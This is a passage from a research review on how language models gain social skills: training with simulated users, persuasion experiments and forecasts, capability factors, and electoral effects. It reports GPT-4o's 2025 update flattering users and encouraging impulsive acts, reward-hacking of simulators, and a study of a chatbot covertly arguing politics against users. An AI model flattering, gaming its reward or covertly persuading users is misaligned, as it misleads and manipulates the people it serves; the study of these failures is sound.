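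Yu and colleagues argue that the model did not merely learn to exploit its judge or partner, because it improved with all five judges and all five partners tested. But the gain over imitation alone varied a lot between partners. It was 1.48 points with GPT-4o and only 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the full set of tasks, training also lowered the score for keeping secrets from −0.09 to −0.61, on a scale from −10 to 0. The reward did not include secrecy, and a model that shares more information may gain knowledge and build relationships more easily.

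### Simulated users who need comfort

Developers can have a model play the user and rate the user's feelings after each reply, instead of having a judge grade the finished conversation. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, applied this method to emotional support. It used DeepSeek-V3 to play users, each with a personality, a problem, a goal and a hidden wish. After every reply, DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how the reply made the user feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100, and then writes the user's answer. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward for the conversation.

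A language model makes the final judgement behind these rewards. The researchers call the rewards verifiable because the simulator follows set steps and gives reasons for each change. Those reasons make the judgement easier to inspect, but they don't verify it in the way that running a program shows whether it works.

Training on 500 scenarios raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the researchers' main test from 13.3 to 79.2, close to GPT-4o's 79.9. The share of conversations that ended with a very low emotion score fell from 76% to 9%. The best-scoring version wrote out its thoughts before each reply, and the same training method reached 61.7 without this step. Mathematics scores hardly changed.

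DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, so the score may partly reflect the kinds of replies DeepSeek-V3 responds well to. The gain was smaller in everyday chat, where the trained model's score rose from 37.8 to 62.1. GPT-4o scored 80.9 there. When the researchers made the simulated users more reserved and harder to please, the trained model's score on the main test dropped from 79.2 to 59.6.

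Training with the harder users from the start produced a score of only 44.7 with those users, compared with 59.6 from training with the easier ones. A weak model that almost never pleases its users gets little information about which replies are better. Developers therefore have to make the simulator realistic and match its difficulty to the model's ability.

During training, the model praised users more and expressed deep empathy more often, but still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues see this as a move towards genuine empathy, though it could also be a move towards flattery. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the simulated user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the other person to agree. A model can score well in these scenarios by agreeing, whether or not the user is right.

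In earlier work, the simulator's scores correlated with established measures of empathy, which supports using it as a rough guide. But the main experiments did not test whether the trained model comforts real people better.

### Simulated listeners for persuasion

Cheng and You (2025) took a similar approach to persuasion in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. They started from an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender influences a rational receiver by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose a buyer thinks a used car has a 30% chance of being sound and will buy if the chance is at least 50%. If an inspection passes every sound car and no others, the seller makes a sale 30% of the time. If it also passes three in seven of the unsound cars, 60% of cars pass, and half of those are sound. A buyer who knows exactly how the inspection works will still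 buy a car that passes, so the seller doubles sales without lying.

The experiment itself used a simpler reward. The listener, Llama 3.1 8B, stated its position on a claim on a seven-point scale, and the persuader was rewarded for moving that position. Cheng and You trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, as the persuader on about 2,700 examples, then tested it in three-round conversations with the same listener and with two others. The table shows the average movement in scale points for one of the two training algorithms (the other gave similar results), with DeepSeek-R1 without this training for comparison.

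| Simulated listener | Before training | After training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

The gain partly carried over to the new listeners, so the model had learned more than the weaknesses of one listener. But the choice of listener affected the score far more than training did. Replacing Llama with Mistral as the listener raised the untrained model's score by 1.13 points, while training raised it by 0.17 with the original listener. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 still scored higher than the trained model with every listener.

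Forty-five people read conversations in which DeepSeek-R1 persuaded the simulated listener, and judged whether the listener's changes of mind were reasonable. Their judgements support using the listener as a stand-in for a person, at least when DeepSeek-R1 is the persuader. Nobody tried to persuade the participants themselves, so Cheng and You did not test whether the trained model had become more persuasive to people.

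### A persuader that only repeats itself

Training with a simulated listener works only if the listener responds to the same things as people do. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested whether the choice of simulator changes which persuader looks best. They compared three:

- an ordinary language model with a prompt to play the listener;
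- the same kind of model with a description of how the listener's beliefs are connected;
- a system that stores the listener's beliefs as probabilities outside the language model. It splits each message into separate claims, updates the related beliefs by fixed rules, and then has a language model write the reply.

Five of the six persuaders were large models from 2026: GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Claude Opus 4.7. The sixth was a template that only stated, at every turn, that the claim was true or that it was false. Each persuader had 405 conversations with each simulator.

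The template ranked second of six with the ordinary simulator, first with the one that had the added description, and last with the third. In another test, the ordinary simulator's support for letting governments censor the internet started at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5's arguments left it there, while the template raised it to 0.92.

The third simulator is more believable on this point, but its overall accuracy is uncertain. GPT-5.4 scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and about 64 for each of the other two simulators, but this is again one model judging another. In a small test of how well the simulators predicted real people's final beliefs, all three had almost the same error. Moore and colleagues did not test the six persuaders on people, so the true ranking is unknown.

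Such errors are more harmful in training than in testing. A flawed simulator used for testing puts a few existing persuaders in the wrong order, but reinforcement learning tries many kinds of reply and strengthens those that score highest, so it tends to find the simulator's flaws. A model trained with either of the first two simulators could learn to repeat its claim, which would raise its score but make it less convincing to people. Moore and colleagues warn against using simulators as training targets for this reason.

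Testing a trained model with several simulators is a partial safeguard, and Yu and colleagues and Cheng and You both did something similar. But the two simulators that ranked the template near the top were probably both wrong. Simulators built from similar language models can share the same flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a modest experiment with people.

People also differ in ways that a simulator with one typical response would miss. When GPT-5 tried to persuade real participants, Moore and colleagues found two groups of similar size. One group barely changed their opinions, while the other moved a lot early in the conversation and then drifted partly back. A model trained on the average of the two might learn a strategy that suits neither group.

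### When users' approval is the reward

Feedback from real people can also train the wrong behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much more flattering. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

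One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give to replies. These ratings are plentiful and almost free, and a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal takes away 1 point for a flattering reply, users' ratings add 2 points, and the ratings have a weight w in the total. The effect of flattery on the reward is

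2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

Flattery lowers the reward when w is below one third and raises it when w is above one third. A small increase in the weight can therefore reverse what the model learns. The numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. The automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery, and the company went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision.

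The trial with users could not have revealed the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the reward. A person may enjoy a reply that encourages a bad decision and regret it a month later. To detect that, developers would have to measure something other than immediate approval, such as whether users still thought the advice was good later. Such data is even slower and more expensive to collect than conversations.

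Thumbs-up ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also included newer data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the problem. It did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the ratings.

### Which pre-training text matters?

All of these methods start with a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, which is probably why a few hundred or a few thousand scenarios can change its behaviour so much. The 500 scenarios in RLVER are far too few to teach a model what embarrassment or grief is, but they may be enough to teach it to respond to those feelings before offering advice. If so, the model gets much of its social knowledge from pre-training and learns how to use it in post-training.

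There is much less evidence on which text supplies that knowledge. Online discussions contain disagreements and replies, novels describe what characters think and feel, and film scripts consist mostly of dialogue. Each could teach something different. Public text probably lacks much of ordinary social life, because most everyday conversation is spoken or private.

The most specific finding is the link, described in the previous section, between the word "thinks" and mistaken beliefs. But the researchers tested it without changing the model's training text.

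The earlier results are based on the total amount of text, whatever its type, so a trillion additional tokens of computer code count the same as a trillion additional tokens of conversation.

The studies of Meena and BlenderBot do not settle the question either, because neither compared its chatbot with an otherwise identical one trained on books or news.

To measure how much one type of text contributes, researchers would have to train the same model twice, for example once with online discussions and once with an equal amount of other text in their place, and then give both versions the same post-training. None of the studies of conversation, persuasion or theory of mind described so far used this comparison. Researchers therefore don't know how much conversational text a model needs, whether fiction helps it understand people's beliefs, or whether dialogue written by other models can replace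 dialogue between people.

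## Do social skills rise with general capability?

Some social skills rise closely with general capability, but others depend more on post-training. Researchers can estimate the first kind from tests of knowledge and mathematics, which are cheap to run, but they have to measure the second kind separately. The main studies of general capability include almost no social tests, so they provide little evidence about which skills belong to which kind.

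### How to extract a general score

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and two related methods summarise this pattern. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Factor analysis assumes that a hidden quantity influences all the tests, and separates its influence from what is specific to each test.

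The models and scores in this example are invented:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Comforting | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 45 | −2.31 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 70 | 0.38 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 70 | 0.38 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 55 | 1.54 |

The first step is to put the tests on a common scale, by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The next is to calculate the correlations between tests. Here knowledge and mathematics correlate at 0.80, while comforting correlates with each of them at only 0.32. The weighted sum that captures the most variation is then

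general score = 0.65 × knowledge + 0.65 × mathematics + 0.41 × comforting

This first component accounts for 67% of the total variation across the three tests. It accounts for 83% of the variation in each of knowledge and mathematics, but only 33% of the variation in comforting. Model D has the highest general score but ranks third in comforting.

If we leave out the comforting test, the first component captures 90% of the variation instead of 67%, because the two remaining tests are more alike. A study can therefore find a very strong general factor simply because it doesn't test the skills that would weaken it.

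How well a general score predicts a social score depends on the correlation between them, r. The typical error of a straight-line prediction is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the social score. The error is 24% of that standard deviation when r is 0.97, 44% when r is 0.9, and 87% when r is 0.5, which is hardly better than guessing the average every time.

### General factors without social tests

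Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for an equivalent of the general intelligence factor that psychologists find in people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also looks for a general factor. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to predict difficult skills from simple tests.

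| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured by the main factor | Social tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | None |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% | None |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% | None named |

For comparison, the general factor in people usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in test performance. But the tests for models cover a narrow range of subjects, mostly knowledge, mathematics, programming, reading and common sense. The closest to a social test is HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene, such as a woman trying to bathe a dog. Ilić and Gignac also used questions on business ethics, which test knowledge of the subject. They say their general factor may be somewhat inflated because the tests are so similar, with no spatial tests, for example. The lack of social tests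 could have the same effect.

Ruan and colleagues found that, within a model family, the general score rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The slope and starting level differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. The researchers also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is encouraging for predicting social skills because it shows that simple tests can predict a more complex skill that they don't measure directly.

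However, Ruan and colleagues based their main analysis on models that had only been through pre-training, to avoid the complications of post-training, though they report similar results for post-trained models. Developers decide much of how a model behaves toward people during post-training, and two models with the same knowledge can respond very differently to someone who is upset.

Correlated scores may also reflect the passage of time. If developers improve mathematics and conversation every year by unrelated methods, newer models will do better at both, and the two scores will correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* checks for this by removing the steady rise over time, and the correlations between the tests all stay positive. A social test would need the same check.

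The number of factors isn't settled either. *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* points out that different studies have found one, two or three, depending on the models and tests. Such an analysis also misses any skill that every model has, because the models don't vary in it. If all the models in a study could hold a polite conversation, politeness would not appear as a factor, however much it mattered to users. The paper promotes its own alternative, but this objection applies whether or not that alternative is better.

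### A separate score for understanding other minds

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) introduced that alternative, called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". The researchers decided in advance on 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, instead of looking for factors in the scores. One of these demands is a social skill, modelling other minds, which is essentially theory of mind.

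GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on each kind of demand, from 0 (none) to 5 (very high). A false-belief story like the one about Anna's keys might get a 4 for modelling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of questions.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. To score a model on one ability, they kept only the questions that demanded that ability at least as much as any other, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which it would get half the questions right, so a model with an ability of 4 would get more than half right at level 3. Unlike a factor score, this number does not change when someone adds another model to the study.

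Reasoning training clearly raised the score for modelling other minds. Models without it generally levelled off at around level 4, while reasoning models still answered some of the hardest questions correctly. Even a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs showed the advantage. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, also mentions that GPT-5 improved at interpreting what users intend.

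Abilities generally rose with model size, but in nearly all of the 18 areas they rose little between the second-largest and the largest model of a family. That step was from 90 billion to 405 billion parameters for the Llama models, and from 14 billion to 32 billion for the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Knowledge depended mainly on size, whereas the ability to model other minds improved more as logical reasoning did, with both size and reasoning training.

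This suggests that general capability has at least two parts, knowledge and reasoning, and that written questions about other minds depend heavily on reasoning. A large model that knows a lot could therefore do worse on such questions than a smaller model that reasons well.

These results are uncertain, partly because only about 300 questions could be used to score this ability, and just 13 of them were at the highest level. If a model gets about half of those 13 right, its true success rate could be from about 23% to 77%. The reasoning models also differed from the others in more than reasoning. The small ones had learned from a much larger model, so their results do not show what a small model could learn without that help. In the earlier comparisons of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, reasoning helped on only some tests.

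The way the researchers selected questions also makes it hard to separate social skills from other abilities. A question rated 4 for modelling other minds may also be rated 4 for logical reasoning, since they excluded only questions where another demand was rated higher. A model that improved only at logic could therefore score higher on modelling other minds. To separate the two, the researchers would need enough questions that are hard socially but easy in every other way.

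Few benchmarks contain such questions, and most of the 20 in the study required no social skills at all. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a given question correctly. It predicted almost as well when they used only the six most useful ratings, which did not include modelling other minds. That may just be because the benchmarks rarely test the skill.

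The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* plots ADeLe scores for 21 models against their release dates. It combines the 18 abilities into ten groups, and the best scores rose steadily in all ten, including the one for modelling other minds. A single general capability could explain this pattern, but so could separate improvements made over the same years. The data includes no Claude models and no questions above level 5, so the scores of the strongest models are less certain.

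### Emotional intelligence and general knowledge

The closest known match between a social test and a general one is in the original 2023 *EQ-Bench* paper. Models' scores on its 60 questions about characters' emotions correlated at 0.97 with their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The paper suggests that the two tests may capture similar aspects of broad intelligence.

One possible explanation for a correlation this high is a shared cause. Children's shoe sizes and reading scores, for example, are correlated because both rise with age. More pre-training could similarly improve both a model's knowledge and its understanding of emotions, which would still be real and separate skills.

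The other possibility is that EQ-Bench is mostly another test of reading and following instructions. To answer its questions, a model has to read a dialogue, follow instructions and give several numerical ratings in the right format. A weak model may fail at any of these steps before its understanding of emotions matters. If so, a rising score would be weak evidence of improving emotional intelligence.

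The correlation alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a training experiment could. Researchers could train a model to respond better to emotions without adding to its general knowledge, then test it on EQ-Bench and MMLU. If its EQ-Bench score rose and its MMLU score didn't, EQ-Bench would be measuring something that MMLU misses. If neither score changed even though people found the model clearly more understanding, EQ-Bench would be missing the skill it is supposed to measure.

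The 0.97 also comes from models that differed widely in ability, which tends to raise a correlation. Suppose we look only at a group of similar models, whose general scores have a standard deviation k times that of the full set. If the scatter around the line stays the same, the correlation within the group is

r′ = rk ÷ √(1 − r² + r²k²)

The correlation of 0.97 between EQ-Bench and MMLU scores would be lower among models with similar scores. If the standard deviation of scores were a third as large, the correlation would drop to 0.80, and if it were a fifth as large, to 0.62. The two benchmarks could therefore separate weak models from strong ones almost identically and still rank the leading models differently. The 0.97 figure is also from 2023, and it applies to the original EQ-Bench questions, not to the role-play conversations in EQ-Bench 3.

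### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known general score is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates using Ho and colleagues' method for combining test results. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores other models relative to them, so a model halfway between the two in estimated capability would score 140.

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, the tests behind the index fall into five groups: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. None of these groups covers social skills. Writing comes closest, because a persuasive message or a kind reply has to be well written, but a model can write an excellent story and still comfort a grieving person poorly.

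The index could still predict social skills such as persuasion without testing them, just as simple tests predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same models' scores on social tests and on the index. *Frontier Lag* lists 53 models that appear both in Epoch's data from April 2026 and in Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies. Comparing those two sets of scores would be a start, but Chatbot Arena ratings only partly reflect social skill because people also use it to ask for code and facts.

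The 2026 comparison of nine persuasion tests used a similar method with a simpler capability score and found correlations with persuasion ranging from −0.57 to 0.90. A single capability index would therefore predict some kinds of persuasion well and others badly.

Ho and colleagues designed their method so that others can add new tests. Someone could add a social test, but the method would place it on the same single scale as mathematics and coding. If social skill is partly separate from general capability, the curve for that test would fit badly, and some models would do much better or worse than expected from their place on the index. Those errors would be more informative than the new index, because they would show which models have social strengths that general capability does not explain.

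### Social skill as part of general capability

On one view, social skills are general abilities applied to people. Comforting someone requires understanding what they wrote, remembering what they said earlier and knowing how people usually react to loss. Persuading them requires relevant facts and a coherent argument. Both tasks draw on knowledge and reasoning, so a model that improves in these areas should also get better with people, even if its developer never works on social skills.

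The view that social skills rise with general capability fits skills that a model can show in a written answer. Recognising emotions in a dialogue is the clearest example, because of the EQ-Bench result. Giving sensible replies also fits, since Google's larger LaMDA models generally did better at this even without fine-tuning. So does honest argument, where the test that asked models to argue for a social or political claim was the most closely tied to general capability. Questions about beliefs fit less closely, because larger models usually score higher on them but a change of wording can undo much of the gain.

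Post-training can raise general capability too, so the social gains it produces don't necessarily count against this view. The 32-billion-parameter model that learned from DeepSeek-R1 answered 74.8% of ADeLe questions correctly, compared with 68.3% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model. When reasoning training improves both logic and the understanding of other minds, the social gain may be part of the general one.

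### Social skill as a result of post-training

The opposing view is that general capability limits how well a model can deal with people, while post-training determines much of how it behaves. A model that can recognize a user's decision as bad may still praise it because its training rewarded approval, and its general capability scores would not show this.

The best evidence comes from cases where a social score changed and general ability did not. Tencent's training with simulated users greatly raised a small model's emotional support score, while its mathematics scores hardly changed. The reward model in the UK persuasion experiments is stronger evidence because it made the same Llama models more persuasive to real people, not just simulated ones.

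Older evidence comes from models that share a base. Dolly and Oasst, both fine-tuned versions of Pythia, a family of open models, scored 98 and 107 in *Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models*, where the weakest model, OpenAI's DaVinci, scored 87. But Alpaca and Vicuna, both fine-tuned versions of LLaMA, scored almost the same as each other, at 104 and 105. Fine-tuning can therefore make a difference on such a test, though it doesn't always.

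Even if post-training mostly brings out abilities that pre-training created, as a supporter of the first view could argue, a general score can still mispredict social skills. If developers bring out different amounts of the same hidden ability in two models, the score will give the same prediction for both and be wrong about at least one.

This second view fits warmth, flattery, keeping secrets and the willingness to manipulate. Developers can raise or lower each of these without making a model more or less capable, and a more capable model can even score lower. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored below GPT-4o on relationships in the role-play tests.

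AI models' ability to persuade real people rises with general capability in some comparisons but not consistently in others. Among open models with the same fine-tuning, persuasiveness rose with training compute, as general capability does. Among leading commercial models, persuasiveness was only weakly related to capability. Capability matters a great deal among the open models because the gap between the small and large ones is wide. The leading commercial models can all write a coherent argument, so differences in post-training and prompts can have more influence on which one persuades best.

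## What can be forecast about future social skills?

If current trends continue, growth in training compute alone should make AI models about 1 percentage point more persuasive each year. We can forecast persuasion because experiments on real people have measured how it changes with compute. Researchers have no comparable estimate for conversation, and their estimate for reasoning about other minds is hard to trust. Even the persuasion forecast could easily be wrong, because a single post-training update has changed a model's persuasiveness by as much as the trend predicts over three years. A larger effect in an experiment also may not mean more influence on an election.

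### A forecast for persuasion

Training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. In the 2025 UK experiments, ten times the compute added 1.59 points of opinion change across the 17 models without special training for persuasion. The expected yearly gain is therefore

1.59 × log10(5) ≈ 1.1 points

This estimate leaves out better training methods. If new methods cut the compute needed for the same performance to a third every year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. If persuasion benefits fully from that growth, the yearly gain is 1.59 × log10(15), or about 1.9 points.

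| Assumption | Growth per year | Expected gain (points a year) | Range across the slope's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 5 times | 1.1 | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| Compute and threefold efficiency | 15 times | 1.9 | 1.3 to 2.5 |
| Compute and sixfold efficiency | 30 times | 2.3 | 1.6 to 3.1 |
| Compute only, using the slope for commercial models | 5 times | 0.2 | −0.8 to 1.3 |

The last row uses the slope for models with their developers' own post-training, which are the models most people talk to. For these models, the data can't rule out that persuasiveness stays the same or falls as compute grows. All the ranges would be wider if they included the uncertainty in the growth rates.

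If a model moves opinion by 12 points in 2026, compute growth alone should bring its 2029 successor to a little over 15. Hackenburg and colleagues already measured 15.9 points in 2025 in conversations that combined the most effective models, prompts and training. Someone who wants a more persuasive system may therefore gain more from using known methods than from waiting three years for a larger model.

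### Will the slope hold?

The largest model in the best-controlled evidence is Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used roughly 14 times as much compute, and three more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply that by 125. The forecast therefore depends on a straight-line trend continuing far beyond the models that researchers have compared under equal conditions.

The line may already be flattening, since the gain between the two largest Llama models was small. At their rate of about 1 point per tenfold increase in compute, the yearly gain would be 0.7 points instead of 1.1. But the gain between those two models is too uncertain to justify lowering the forecast more than slightly.

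The slope could also change because people become harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a small amount of teaching about AI makes people harder for AI to persuade. If experience with chatbots has a similar effect, new participants in 2029 could be persuaded less than those in 2025, and the same model would get a lower score. Researchers would have to retest an old model to notice this change.

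### Do efficiency gains carry over?

Persuasion may benefit from only part of the efficiency gains that researchers have estimated, largely from tests of mathematics and reasoning. If f is the part that carries over, and efficiency improves threefold a year, the yearly gain is

1.59 × (log10(5) + f × log10(3))

This gives 1.1 points when f is zero, 1.5 when it is one half and 1.9 when it is one. No experiment has measured f. Measuring it would require models that reach the same general capability with different amounts of compute, all tested on people with the same prompt.

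The value plausibly lies between zero and one. A method that helps a model learn more facts from the same text should also help it argue, since models persuade partly by giving people information, but a method that mainly improves answers to programming questions may not make it any more persuasive. The value could be negative for a while if developers train their models to avoid pushing opinions.

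Even if f is zero for the most persuasive models, efficiency gains make models cheaper to train and use, so more people can run one as persuasive as the best of 2025.

### How much room do opinion scales leave?

On a scale from 0 to 100, an average participant who starts at 50 can move at most 50 points. An effect of 12 points is well below that, so if it grows by 1.1 points a year, the end of the scale should not limit it soon.

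The limit may be closer if many people hardly move at all, as happened with about half of those who talked with GPT-5 in the study by Moore and colleagues. Suppose half of all participants never move and everyone starts at 50. The highest possible average effect is then 25 points, and an average of 12 means the other half has already moved 24 of its 50 points. Further gains would get harder well before the average reached 25. In this example, progress would depend on finding arguments that persuade the people who don't respond now, and the slope doesn't show whether larger models can do that.

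### Jumps from post-training

Applying the forecast to past models shows how uneven progress can be. From GPT-3.5 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the slope predicts a gain of 1.9 points, but persuasiveness did not change. The March 2025 version then gained about 3.2 points, while the compute trend predicts a gain of only about 0.6 points over those seven months.

From GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4o, a period of a little over two years, the average gain was roughly 1.5 points a year. This falls between the forecasts with compute alone and with threefold efficiency, so the average was about right, although all of the gain came in the last few months. The check covers a single series of models and uses the same experiments that produced the slope, so it is better evidence of the size of the jumps than of the accuracy of the trend.

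A forecast for the next model from a particular company should therefore have a wide range, perhaps from a loss of a few points to a gain of 4 or more. The choice of prompt adds uncertainty, as GPT-5's poor results with the information prompt showed. The average over many companies and several years should be easier to predict, unless developers all start or stop training for persuasion at the same time.

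### Beliefs and conversation

A similar calculation for reasoning about other minds shows why a slope alone isn't enough. In the study of 41 open models, accuracy on belief questions rose by 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. If developers divide a fivefold increase in compute evenly between parameters and text, parameters grow by √5, or about 2.2 times, a year. The expected gain is

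8 × log10(2.2) ≈ 2.8 points a year

The best model in that study scored about 8 points below people, so the gap would close in three years. But neither larger size nor reasoning training has consistently raised such scores, so the three-year figure is not a useful forecast even for these questions. It is even less useful for predicting when models will be able to act on what someone believes.

The available scores for conversation are even less useful for forecasting. Goal scores in role-play are already close to their maximum, and Elo ratings don't measure how far any model is from a good human conversation partner.

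### How earlier forecasts have turned out

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They treated social intelligence as one of three barriers that would protect the other jobs. To judge how much social intelligence a job needs, they used four items from a US government database of occupations: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

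The barrier has held up worst for persuasion by text, where models now do better than professional canvassers in experiments. It has held up better in jobs that need a body and a face, since a canvasser also has to stop strangers and keep them on the doorstep, and a carer has to help someone out of bed. Frey and Osborne predicted which jobs computers could take over within a decade or two, so a model's lead in a nine-minute chat does not prove them wrong about the occupation, but it does mean that a high score for "persuasion" in a job description is no longer good evidence that the job is safe from automation.

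Surveys and forecasting sites tend to cover whole jobs or general intelligence, so their answers are hard to use for forecasting social skills. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers expected machines to be able to work in retail by 2031, but retail work requires handling goods as well as talking to customers. On Metaculus, a site where people submit forecasts, a long-running question about the first general AI system requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test and a robot to assemble a model car. AI could pass the Turing test years before it meets the robot requirement, so the forecast date is at best a latest date for passing the Turing test.

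Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was more specific in October 2023. He expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in Tadepalli). Whether he has been right so far depends on what counts as superhuman. Models beat champion debaters in text conversations, which is more than most people expected in 2023. But they only tied with coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and length, and nobody has shown a comparable advantage outside experiments. Checking whether superhuman persuasion came first would also require a test for superhuman general intelligence, and there is no agreed one.

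Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that many people, possibly including himself, would be completely won over by "super persuasive super intelligences". *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (IBTimes UK, 2026) points out that he offered no evidence that such systems exist. He also gave no date or measure, so his forecast can't be tested.

### From an experiment to an election

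Participants in an experiment have agreed to take part and are usually paid. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli makes a similar argument and adds that participants tend to trust the AI by default and may not hold their opinions strongly.

A simple formula shows how much attention matters:

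average effect = share who talk × effect on those who talk × share of the effect that lasts

Tadepalli cites a 2026 US midterm campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of whom replied. If those who replied moved by 10 points, about as much as people in experiments, the average effect on all the voters targeted would be 0.17 points. In the UK experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. At that rate, the campaign's average effect would fall to about 0.07 points after a month.

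If the persuasion trend continued for a year, the immediate figure would rise from 0.17 to 0.19. Doubling the response rate would raise it from 0.17 to 0.34. For this kind of campaign, then, getting twice as many people to reply would matter more than several years of better models.

The real effect may be smaller than in this example. Only 10% to 20% of the voters who replied stayed in contact with the chatbot for an hour or more. But the conversations in the UK experiments lasted nine minutes, so an hour is a demanding standard.

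### Eight weeks with a chatbot

The best direct test of covert influence is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

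| Condition | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 | 1 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert arguments. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04, so the covert effect might be zero. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would make the estimate more precise.

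This result is much more informative than comparing an experiment with an election, because the same study measured both kinds of persuasion. The large effect of the open conversation shows that these people were not especially hard to persuade. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

The experiment covered one economic policy, which may seldom come up in everyday requests, such as for a recipe or help with an email. A chatbot that steered conversations towards politics would get more chances to argue, though users might notice. The result also does not show what happens when people bring up politics themselves.

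### What the midterm elections show

Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is weaker. According to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on ads made with AI. More than 90% of that supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Tadepalli adds that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas successful AI persuasion should have produced a late swing towards Republicans.

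But these advertisements were mostly videos, which can't answer a viewer's objections, so their failure is weak evidence about conversations. One showed a Senate candidate and his allies hiding inside a Trojan horse, and a Democratic strategist told NHPR that such absurd scenes may be why the advertisements failed. Many other things also affect an election's outcome, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. A polling error of four points could hide an effect of a few tenths of a point in either direction.

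His evidence on foreign influence has a similar limit. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five, and none got above level 2 on a six-level scale of how far an operation spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else answered. This supports the view that attention is scarce, but it does not show how persuasive the posts would have been to people who read them. OpenAI could also only report operations it had found.

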